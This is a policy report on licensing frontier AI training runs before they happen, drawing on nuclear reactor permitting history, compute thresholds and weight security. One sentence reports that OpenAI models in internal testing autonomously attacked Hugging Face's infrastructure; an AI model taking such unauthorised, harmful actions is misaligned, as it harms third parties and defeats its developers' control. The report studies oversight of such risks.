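# Licensing AI training on predicted capabilities: precedents from construction permits, drug trials and environmental review

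## Why decide about an AI model before it is trained?

A pre-training permit is a hypothetical license that a company would need before training a frontier AI model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A regulator would grant or refuse the permit based on a forecast of what the finished model could do, because there would be no model to test yet. Regulators of nuclear reactors, new drugs and large public projects have based decisions on forecasts for decades. Some of those forecasts were badly wrong, which makes the record useful to anyone who wants to license AI this way.

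### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random and which software adjusts repeatedly as it works through examples. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict what comes next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in AI mostly harness the intelligence produced by this one simple process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

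In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards the outputs that score well. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from work done after pretraining, and from letting models compute for longer during use, rather than from larger models alone. Anyone judging a model before pretraining therefore has to guess at the effect of later steps that the developer may not have planned yet.

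A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations are standard sets of questions. In others, known as red-teaming, specialists probe the model for a particular dangerous skill. Both need a model to test, and before the training run there are only a plan, a dataset, some code and a budget of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) states that developers can run capability evaluations only during and after development. The earliest real test is on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Before that, a developer can only forecast the model's capabilities, and Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts still highly unreliable in 2024.

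### The timing problem

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The model would already have had this capability before the test, when its weights were stored on the company's servers and the law did not yet require the safeguards.

Once a model is trained, someone could steal its weights. The thief would get everything the training run produced, without the monitoring and filters that the company puts around its own service. RAND, a research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled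 hackers who work for a government.

A company may also use a model internally before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. It drew a comparison with pathogen research and nuclear technology, where governments demand strong security long before deployment. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, then in internal testing, had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Internal use does not always lead quickly to release. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*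 (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above the strongest model Anthropic had released.

Lawmakers who want to act earlier have mostly used a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 of these chips running for ten and a half weeks. A company has to arrange for that many chips in advance, so it can estimate the total before the run starts, and the owner of the data center can check the figure.

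Compute measures how much work went into training a model, and it is an increasingly loose guide to what the model can do. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them. Compute is a loose guide partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning involved usually added only about 1% to the compute used in the models they looked at.

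Developers can also stay under a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that someone has already trained, or using a lot of computation when the model is run. A threshold can also flag harmless models, since some that take enormous computation will be harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that officials can estimate compute before a model exists, but advises against using it alone. Heim and Koessler favor thresholds, but only as a first filter. A regulator can use compute to choose which training runs to examine, but needs other information to decide what to do about them.

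### Rules that run on forecasts

Regulators can learn a lot by measuring a model's capabilities, but only after it is trained. Compute is known earlier but is a crude indicator of capability. To decide about a particular model before training, a regulator would need to estimate its capabilities from the inputs alone. A law built on such an estimate is a prediction-based rule, meaning that its duties depend on what something is forecast to do rather than on measurements of what it does. For example, a school district follows a prediction-based rule when it closes its schools because forecasters expect a foot of snow.

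The district can make two kinds of error. A false clearance occurs when officials rely on a forecast that conditions will be acceptable and they are not, as when schools open on a forecast of flurries and a blizzard strands the buses. A false alarm occurs when the district closes schools and the day stays dry. Unless forecasts improve, a stricter rule reduces false clearances but increases false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader version of this problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

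When a school district closes for bad weather that never arrives, parents know by lunchtime that the closure was needless. A regulator that refuses a training run prevents the model from existing, and the model would have been the best evidence of whether the refusal was right. Mistaken approvals tend to come to light, sometimes disastrously, but most mistaken refusals do not, so any count of a licensing agency's mistakes is likely to include too few refusals.

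### License, disclosure, liability

An ex ante license is official permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity, such as the permit a builder needs before pouring a foundation. It is easy to confuse with two weaker tools, disclosure duties and liability. A disclosure duty only requires the seller of a house to tell buyers about problems such as damp in the basement. Liability makes the builder pay if the balcony falls.

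If the government does nothing, a project that needs a license has to wait, while one subject only to a disclosure duty can go ahead. An official who dislikes what the company has disclosed then needs some other power to stop it. Liability can prevent some harm in advance, because a builder who expects to pay for a fallen balcony will use better bolts. It works less well where the damage could exceed everything the company owns or where nobody can trace the harm to its source, and a stolen AI model could present both problems.

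### The argument for licensing development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for considering licenses to develop AI models as well as licenses to deploy them. The white paper had 24 contributors from think tanks, universities and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Like drug approval, a deployment license would require a company to show that it had met a set of safety standards before putting a model into wide use. The paper argued that this might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can take a model before its release. Companies try models on paid testers and their own staff well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, instead using it to develop intellectual property to sell. The paper added that a regulator that oversees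 development learns about the technology sooner and can adapt its rules faster.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that requiring approval for development is less common than requiring it for sale, but point to two American examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions. People who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must, with some exceptions, register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities. They thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023, and warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

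The first premise of this argument, that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, is a good reason to have somebody watching during training, but an equally good reason to distrust a permit that depends on predicting those capabilities. The white paper largely avoids this problem because the conditions it suggests for a development license concern the developer's conduct: adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. A company could meet the first two without anyone knowing what the model will be able to do. Only the risk assessment requires a forecast, and the white paper expresses the hope that researchers will discover regularities that let developers predict dangerous capabilities and avoid them. A license to train therefore need not depend on predicted capabilities, or may depend on them only in part.

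### The argument against

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson had made the opposing case a few weeks earlier in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. They were responding to a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, at which senators suggested a licensing regime and the witnesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, supported at least part of the idea.

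Thierer and Chilson first object that a new AI agency would add little expertise. A new agency makes sense where it can gather knowledge that government lacks, but AI is a general-purpose form of computation, and knowing how to regulate it in trucks helps little in regulating it in music. Dozens of agencies already have the relevant policy knowledge, and several can order unsafe products off the market. An agency with power over all uses of AI would, they argue, amount to a "shadow legislator". They also expect the regulated companies to capture the regulator, because incumbents who help write the first rules gain by raising their rivals' costs. They saw the warmth between Altman and the senators as a sign of this. Their third objection is that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, which would make many official audits obsolete before anyone finished them. Each required sign-off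 would also give opponents of AI another chance to block it. Thierer and Chilson would instead have regulators examine one application at a time and fill gaps through the agencies that already know the field.

The objection about weekly updates loses most of its force against a license to train, because a frontier training run is rare and expensive and has a definite start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes letting only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, estimates that a few companies can each manage one or two such runs a year. That may now be an underestimate, given Anthropic's three internal models in four months, although several models can share one pretraining run. The objection about expertise is also weaker, because judging a training run takes the common technical core that Thierer and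 Chilson agree exists. Regulation by application starts when someone applies the model to something, so it leaves out stolen copies and models that never leave the company.

A licensing regulator would also be highly vulnerable to capture by the companies it regulates, because it would have only a handful of applicants, all of whom know far more about the technology than its own staff. Anderljung and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal and suggest remedies such as independent experts and cooling-off periods for departing officials. Basing decisions on forecasts would make the problem worse, because the applicant would hold most of the data behind each forecast.

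### Three precedents

Regulators in older licensing regimes have had to deal with incumbents, thin evidence and forecasts prepared by the applicant. This report focuses on three of those regimes. US nuclear regulators have issued construction permits that let a company build a reactor, but not operate it, before engineers had finished the design. A sponsor that files an investigational new drug application with the US Food and Drug Administration can begin giving people an unapproved drug at a dose inferred largely from animals. A US federal agency that plans a major project with significant environmental effects must publish an environmental impact statement, a study of the expected effects, before it decides whether to proceed.

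The same three questions apply to each precedent. Does someone have to forecast a physical quantity, a safe dose, a list of consequences or something else? Whom, if anyone, does the forecast bind once the government has accepted it? And does a wrong forecast lead to an order to stop, an expensive redesign or nothing? The consequences depend a good deal on when someone discovers the error. A half-built reactor holds no fuel, so a regulator that finds a bad forecast during construction faces mainly a financial problem. Partway through training, however, an AI model may already have the capability that the forecast ruled out, and someone may already have copied it.

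## How can a regulator approve a reactor before its design is finished?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a reactor in two steps. The company first gets a construction permit. Once it has a final design, it applies for the operating license it needs to run the plant. To issue the construction permit, the NRC needs grounds for expecting the reactor to be safe, but it does not have to be sure. Its regulations set out what those grounds are.

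### The construction permit

A company that wants a construction permit files a preliminary safety analysis report, which covers the site, the design so far, and how the plant would prevent accidents or limit their damage. The Atomic Energy Commission added this requirement in 1968 to reduce slow exchanges in which its staff asked applicants for missing information, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026 by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

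The conditions for granting a permit are in section 50.35 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.35. In the current text, which FindLaw publishes, the NRC may issue a permit for an incomplete design if it finds four things:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
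2. The applicant will supply the missing technical information in a final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
3. The applicant has described any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a research program reasonably designed to settle the open questions.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions satisfactorily by the latest completion date in its application, and that it can build and run the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

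The NRC must have "reasonable assurance" of a reactor's safety before licensing it. The rule does not specify a probability for this standard.

An applicant under this rule has to state what it does not know. For example, a company that wants to use a new fuel can get a permit before it has learned how the fuel behaves when it overheats, but it has to tell the NRC that this question is open, propose experiments that could answer it, and finish them by a stated date. The NRC then has to forecast both how the research will go and how the reactor will behave. It can accept being wrong about the research as long as the plant holds no fuel.

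A permit authorizes construction, but it does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant has asked for that approval and the NRC has written it into the permit. A company confident about its containment building, for example, can ask the NRC to approve that part early and leave the fuel for later. The NRC may also require regular reports on the research.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires each construction permit to state the earliest and latest dates for completing the plant. The permit expires if the company misses the latest date, unless the regulator extends it for good cause. An extension can also push back the deadline for the company's research. During construction, the permit holder must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to clarify and update its rules on reporting defects (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear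 Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, ISSSource).

To get an operating license, the company must submit its complete final safety analysis report, which it may do in installments. The NRC can then grant the license only if it finds that the final design gives reasonable assurance that running the plant will not endanger public health and safety.

Regulators first wrote this procedure for exceptional cases. In the 1950s the rule was titled "Extended time for providing technical information", and it applied to applicants who could not supply everything at first because of the nature of their project. They received "provisional" permits. The commission was supposed to convert these into final permits once the information arrived, but according to the NRC it almost never did. In 1970 the commission dropped the word "provisional" and kept the criteria, which have not changed since. If a regulator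 accepts incomplete applications, most applicants will probably submit them.

### The breeder near Detroit

The legal basis for the two-step license comes from a dispute over a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build the reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from the center of Toledo. It was a fast breeder, then a relatively new type. Most reactors slow down the neutrons that split their uranium atoms, but this one would use fast neutrons, moving at about 10,000 miles per second. Some of them would escape into a surrounding blanket of uranium and turn it into plutonium, which is also a fuel, so the reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed.

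The company planned several layers of protection. If the reaction began to run away, eight boron rods hanging from an electromagnet would drop into the reactor and shut it down. The steel shell around the building could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, a larger explosion than any expert who later testified thought at all likely.

The commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the plans and wrote a report that the Supreme Court described as "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to operate. In August 1956 the commission issued a provisional permit anyway, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. The permit barred the company from operating the reactor until a final report showed that the final design was safe.

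Three labor unions, including the auto workers' union, asked the commission to withdraw the permit. The commission held hearings from January to August 1957 and confirmed the permit in May 1959. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. It limited this finding to the provisional permit and warned that it would require greater assurance before letting the reactor operate. The commission also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It had reasonable assurance that research would establish "whether or not" this was so before the reactor started up.

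The commission was fairly sure that research would show whether this particular reactor was safe, but it only tentatively believed that reactors of this general type would turn out to be safe. The unions argued that this was not enough to justify starting construction. In June 1960 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that the commission had to make the same safety finding before construction as it would before operation. It also held that the commission needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large population center, and had found none.

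### Why the Supreme Court accepted a weaker finding

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, began with the text of the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a step-by-step procedure in which a company got a permit, built the plant, and then applied to run it. Under the commission's rule, officials judged the general type of reactor before construction, when their information was necessarily incomplete, and the final design before operation. Brennan saw no reason to treat the two findings as equally demanding.

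He also thought the commission had a good practical reason for the difference. Reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve a problem that seemed insuperable, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself." If the commission had required a definitive safety finding before construction, it could have approved only reactors that engineers already understood well, and nobody would have learned much by building them.

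Much of the rest of the opinion concerned what Congress knew about the two-step practice. The joint committee that oversaw atomic energy had heard about it many times and never suggested a change. The commission had followed it for all nine developmental power reactors that had received provisional permits. Industry witnesses had complained in 1954 that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Congress left the bill as it was, which suggested to the majority that it knew about this risk and meant companies to bear it. Brennan found nothing in the statute or the regulations to support the "compelling reasons" test. He wrote that the commission had to consider the site and had done so.

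The unions mainly feared that the commission would be unable to ignore the company's enormous investment when it decided whether to let the reactor operate. Brennan answered that the law did not allow the commission to consider the investment, a point the government and the company both conceded. The company had known that it might lose everything it spent. Before it could run the reactor, it would have to file a full hazards report, the advisory committee would have to investigate and report publicly, and the commission would have to hold a hearing at which the unions could appear. The unions could then challenge any license in court. Even with a license, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each stage.

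### Justice Douglas's dissent

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought the commission had to settle the question of safety before construction. His legal argument started from the Act's section on construction permits. It required the commission to issue an operating license once a company had finished its plant in line with the permit and the Act, unless someone showed good cause against it. Douglas thought this left no room for a first real decision about safety after the plant was built.

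He also relied on a 1954 Senate exchange. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the commission from issuing construction permits until it had completed the procedures for a full license. Humphrey worried that once a company had built a reactor, the commission would face considerable pressure to let it run. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a license were "equivalent", and Humphrey withdrew the amendment. The majority thought the senators were discussing hearings and public notice rather than the standard of safety.

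Douglas's practical argument has held up better than his reading of the statute. Douglas, who called the commission's approach "light-hearted", wrote that after a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" rather than the public. The company would want to save its investment, and the officials who had approved construction would not want to be responsible for a "white elephant".

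The majority was probably right about the law. The permit section requires a finding that the plant will operate in conformity with the Act, which allows officials to decide about safety after construction. But a ban on considering sunk costs mainly controls what officials write in their decisions. Suppose engineers disagree about whether a cooling system has enough margin, and a finished plant can open only if it does. Nobody can easily tell whether the plant's cost affected how the officials resolved the disagreement.

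Hearings, court review and an independent committee help because they bring in people with no stake in the project. But the committee raised doubts in 1956, and the commission approved construction without resolving them. It later allowed the reactor to operate, and some of the fuel melted in 1966. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if a company asked for permission to use a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars training it.

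### One license instead of two

Companies also complained that under the two-step license they could build a plant and never be allowed to run it. In 1989 the NRC created an alternative in Part 52 of its regulations, a combined license that covers both construction and operation. The company submits its final safety analysis report before it builds, so the NRC judges safety on a much more complete design than it would need for a construction permit.

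The license also lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform on the plant, and the acceptance criteria for each. For a cooling pump, the test might be to run it and measure the flow, and the criterion would be a minimum number of gallons per minute. Once the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria, the company can load fuel and start operating without applying for a second license. The public can ask for a hearing before that point, but only about whether the plant meets the criteria.

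A company can also use a design that the NRC has already certified by regulation. The NRC then does not review the certified parts again for each new plant, and opponents cannot challenge them in the license hearing. In return, the company has less freedom to change the design. It needs an exemption from the NRC to depart in any way from the most important design information, known as Tier 1, at a particular plant. It can make many smaller changes on its own if they meet set criteria.

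Under a construction permit, the NRC accepts uncertainty about the design but can still refuse to let the reactor operate, so the company bears the risk that its research will turn out badly. A combined license requires the company to resolve most of that uncertainty before it builds. The NRC then gives up much of its freedom to reconsider and mostly checks whether the reactor was built as the license describes.

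Preset criteria partly answer Douglas's objection, because officials set the standard for approval before anyone has spent the money. But the criteria catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. A plant could meet every criterion and still have a design flaw that the NRC missed in its original review. This matters more for the first plant of a new type than for the tenth plant of a familiar one. Builders of a first plant are also more likely to need to change something during construction.

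### Kemmerer

In March 2026 the NRC used the two-step procedure for another fast reactor, Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1, which TerraPower is building in Wyoming. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), the reactor is cooled by liquid sodium and produces 345 megawatts of electricity. A store of hot molten salt can temporarily raise the plant's output to 500 megawatts. The NRC had not approved construction of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, or of one cooled by something other than ordinary water in more than 40 years.

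TerraPower filed a 14,000-page application in March 2024, after years of meetings with NRC staff, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). The NRC accepted it for review that May. The staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of their first estimate, as Power Magazine reported. The commissioners voted unanimously for the permit on March 4, 2026, and the NRC issued it on March 9.

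Foley Hoag attributes the speed partly to those early meetings and partly to the design. TerraPower has separated the reactor and its safety systems from the equipment that generates electricity, so the NRC could largely confine its safety review to the reactor. Unlike the Detroit case, which unions contested, this proceeding was uncontested, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*. The commissioners had to decide whether their staff's review was sufficient to support the findings the regulations require.

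Under 10 CFR 50.35, the NRC issued TerraPower's construction permit before receiving the complete final safety analysis report or deciding whether the final design is safe to operate. TerraPower has been preparing its operating license application since then. It also plans to submit topical reports, each on a particular technical subject, that NRC staff can review separately.

The rules for the operating license will probably differ from those that governed the permit. In March, Foley Hoag expected TerraPower to seek its operating license under Part 50, the part of the regulations that governed the permit. By October, TerraPower planned to use the new Part 53 and expected to be the first company to do so. The NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026), dated December 2, waives the fees for the review on the grounds that the case will help the agency refine its approach.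 The NRC is still writing key guidance for Part 53.

Investment in the plant is growing. Construction officially began in April 2026. The lead contractor pulled out in September, but TerraPower still aims to put the plant into service in 2031 (Bleizeffer 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). Foley Hoag puts the federal government's contribution at up to $2 billion. The NRC makes its licensing decisions separately from the department that funds the project, but a refusal in a few years would waste public money as well as TerraPower's.

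### Part 53

The NRC published Part 53 in March 2026, three weeks after it issued the Kemmerer permit. Its older regulations were developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many of them set specific limits on things like temperature and pressure. Companies with other kinds of reactors often had to ask for exemptions from rules that made little sense for their designs. Part 53 applies to any reactor technology and relies more on analysis of which accidents could happen, how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Companies can still choose between a combined license and a construction permit followed by an operating license.

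This change gives an applicant more room to show that an unfamiliar design is safe, but makes the NRC more dependent on the applicant's own risk analysis. A reviewer can easily check a temperature limit, but needs data to dispute an estimate of how often a new kind of pump will fail, and for a new design the applicant may have most of that data. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use test data and analyses from reactor demonstration programs run by the Departments of Energy and War, according to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. This could help reviewers, and the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

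### Starting work before the permit

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger set of changes, just over 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The changes respond to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The October rule on test data was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalized under that order, so the July package was still a proposal at that point.

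One part of the package would change what counts as construction. Under a definition from 2007, a company needs permission before it builds anything with a reasonable connection to radiological safety or national security. The NRC now proposes to require permission only for structures and equipment that have a significant safety function, and only if the way they are built could affect that function. A company could build much of the rest of the plant before it had a permit and without an NRC environmental review. The applicant would do the analysis that determines which parts need permission. The NRC argues that it can control any remaining risk by setting requirements for how the plant operates.

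Another part would create a general license allowing a company to begin some safety-related work as soon as the NRC had formally accepted its application for review. The license would apply only to designs that the NRC had already approved for reuse and that the applicant or another company had already built and put into operation. The new site would also have to fall within the conditions that the NRC had considered for the design. The license would not cover work on the reactor vessel, the coolant system, or the systems that control the reaction and remove heat.

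The general license is the more cautious of the two changes, because the NRC would be relying on a working plant rather than a forecast. The new definition of construction would also cover designs that nobody has built before. Under both changes, companies would spend more money before the NRC made even its preliminary finding, so the pressure Douglas described could start before the first decision instead of the second. For the general license, the NRC gives the same answer Brennan gave in 1961, that the company would build entirely at its own risk and its early work would not affect whether it received a license.

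The executive order also directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is underway. In response, the NRC proposes giving up its power to order changes to a certified design simply to make plants more alike. This is a modest concession because the NRC could still order changes needed for safety. A broader limit would be harder to reconcile with the two-step license, because the case for letting companies build on an unfinished design depends on the regulator being free to demand changes if the research turns out badly.

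## What happened when the forecasts behind nuclear permits were wrong?

US regulators have approved several reactors based on forecasts that proved wrong. Some forecasts were about how the reactor would behave, and others were about how well the company would build it. One plant's future depended on whether local governments would help plan an evacuation. When an error emerged during construction, the loss was mainly financial. At Fermi 1, a breeder reactor near Detroit, and at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the errors emerged after the reactors had started, and fuel melted.

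### Fermi 1

Fermi 1 first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and ran at low power for about two years. According to the NRC, the company began raising the power in December 1965, as soon as it had a license to do so.

The operators then noticed odd temperatures and suspected that something was blocking the coolant. To investigate, they moved some fuel assemblies around and restarted the reactor (Touran, 2022). On October 5, 1966, while slowly increasing power, they had to pull the control rods out further than usual to reach 31 megawatts of heat. Several assemblies were also unusually hot, and a detector picked up a small amount of fission products (Tashimo, 1970, *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work*). The operators shut the reactor down by hand, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped.

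A piece of zirconium had broken loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked about 97% of the sodium flow to two assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. The builders had installed the zirconium in 1959, three years after the commission issued the provisional permit, to protect the reactor if it lost its coolant.

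This accident was at least as much a failure of the operating license review as of the construction permit review. When the commission let the company run the reactor, it had a final design to examine and applied its stricter standard, but it still missed the problem. The requirement to raise power in stages probably did more good than either safety finding, because the blockage showed up at 31 megawatts and would have done more damage at full power.

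The company needed three years and nine months to find the cause, clean up, replace the fuel and restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had raised doubts about the reactor's safety in 1956, reviewed the preparations for the restart (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969). The company shut the reactor down for good in 1972.

### Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, engineers and regulators focused their safety analyses on large, sudden pipe breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979 began with much smaller failures. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the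 core melted. The containment building held, and most of the radioactive material stayed inside.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve in 1977. They also misread it at first but recovered in time. Nobody clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island about the incident.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. In 1980 it published a long list of new requirements for both running plants and plants under construction. Owners had to install instruments that showed the real position of relief valves, improve their control rooms, retrain their operators and put a technical adviser on every shift. Each owner paid for its own changes and usually tried to recover the money from its customers. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, which the owner shared with its customers, its insurers, other utilities and the government.

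The NRC also kept the plant's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, shut until 1985. An order about its restart is dated May 1984, more than five years after the accident (NRC 1984).

Changing a license in response to new knowledge can be slow. People living near Three Mile Island asked for a hearing before the NRC amended the plant's license to allow a release of radioactive gas. The NRC refused because it saw no significant hazard. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to hold any requested hearing before amending a construction permit or operating license. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the ruling would worsen an existing "licensing logjam". Congress later let the NRC hold the hearing after making an amendment if the amendment posed no significant hazard.

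### Zimmer, Midland and Byron

To issue a construction permit, the NRC also has to forecast that the company can build the plant properly. In the early 1980s, this forecast proved wrong for several nearly finished plants.

Workers and a private investigator alleged that the Zimmer nuclear plant, on the Ohio River near Cincinnati, had faulty welds and unreliable inspection records. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted all safety-related construction. The owners had described the plant as 97% complete, but after spending about $1.7 billion they learned that finishing it could cost roughly as much again. In January 1984 they gave up on nuclear power there and converted the plant to burn coal. State regulators barred them from charging customers for much of the loss.

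Poorly compacted soil caused much of the trouble at the Midland plant in Michigan. The builders had put the emergency generator building on it, and by 1978 the building was sinking more than they had predicted. In June 1982 the advisory committee called for a broader assessment of the plant's design and construction. The owner, Consumers Power, abandoned the reactors in 1984 after spending about $4 billion, and came close to bankruptcy. It later converted part of the plant to natural gas.

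The NRC never formally refused either plant an operating license, but it did refuse one to Byron, a plant Commonwealth Edison was building about 17 miles southwest of Rockford, Illinois. On January 13, 1984, a licensing board, which hears disputed cases for the NRC, ruled for the company on seven of the eight disputed issues but denied the license on the eighth, quality assurance, according to the *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*, a draft that one of the parties later wrote for the board.

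The board doubted the contractors' quality inspectors. According to a filing published by the NRC, the contractors had certified these inspectors themselves, under procedures that NRC staff considered defective. If the inspectors were unqualified, their records showing that the welds and wiring were sound could be worthless. The League of Women Voters of Rockford had raised the issue through its lawyer, Jane Whicher. According to a transcript from the NRC, the League said at a later session that nobody would have litigated these problems if it had not raised them.

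Commonwealth Edison appealed. In May 1984 an appeal board agreed that the evidence did not support a license, but it sent the case back for another hearing instead of upholding the refusal. The company had been re-examining the inspectors' earlier work, and the appeal board wanted to know whether the results gave reasonable assurance that the plant was sound. The licensing board heard the new evidence, ruled for the company and withdrew its refusal that October. Byron's first reactor began commercial operation in 1985.

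Congress asked the NRC to study why construction had gone wrong at so many plants, and Altman, Ankrum and Brach reported the results in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*. According to the NRC's summary, the root cause of the major quality problems was that some utility managers failed, or were unable, to manage their projects effectively. An agency can check a design before construction much more easily than it can judge whether a company that has never built a reactor will supervise thousands of contractors well.

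### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company got its construction permit for the Shoreham plant in 1973, when a company did not need an evacuation plan that the surrounding governments would help carry out. In 1980, in response to Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring detailed plans for about ten miles around each plant.

Long Island is narrow and crowded, and people east of the plant would have had to drive past it to get away. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could protect its residents and refused to take part in one. New York's governor supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, which relied on employees to direct traffic, but the company had no legal authority to close roads or order anyone to leave.

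The company received a license for low-power tests in 1985. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan where local governments refused to cooperate. The new rules let the NRC assume that officials would do their best to help in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it.

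Shoreham cost between $5 billion and $6 billion and never operated commercially. Long Island's electricity customers paid for much of it through higher bills. The plant depended on the cooperation of people who had no duty to give it, and nobody had secured that cooperation before the company spent the money. No technical mistake by the NRC's engineers explains the outcome.

### The backfit rule

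The Three Mile Island accident showed that regulators could learn something important after approving dozens of plants. They then had to decide when an owner who had followed the old rules should pay to meet new ones. The NRC decides this under its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109 (current text in the eCFR's *Backfitting*), which took roughly its present form in the 1980s.

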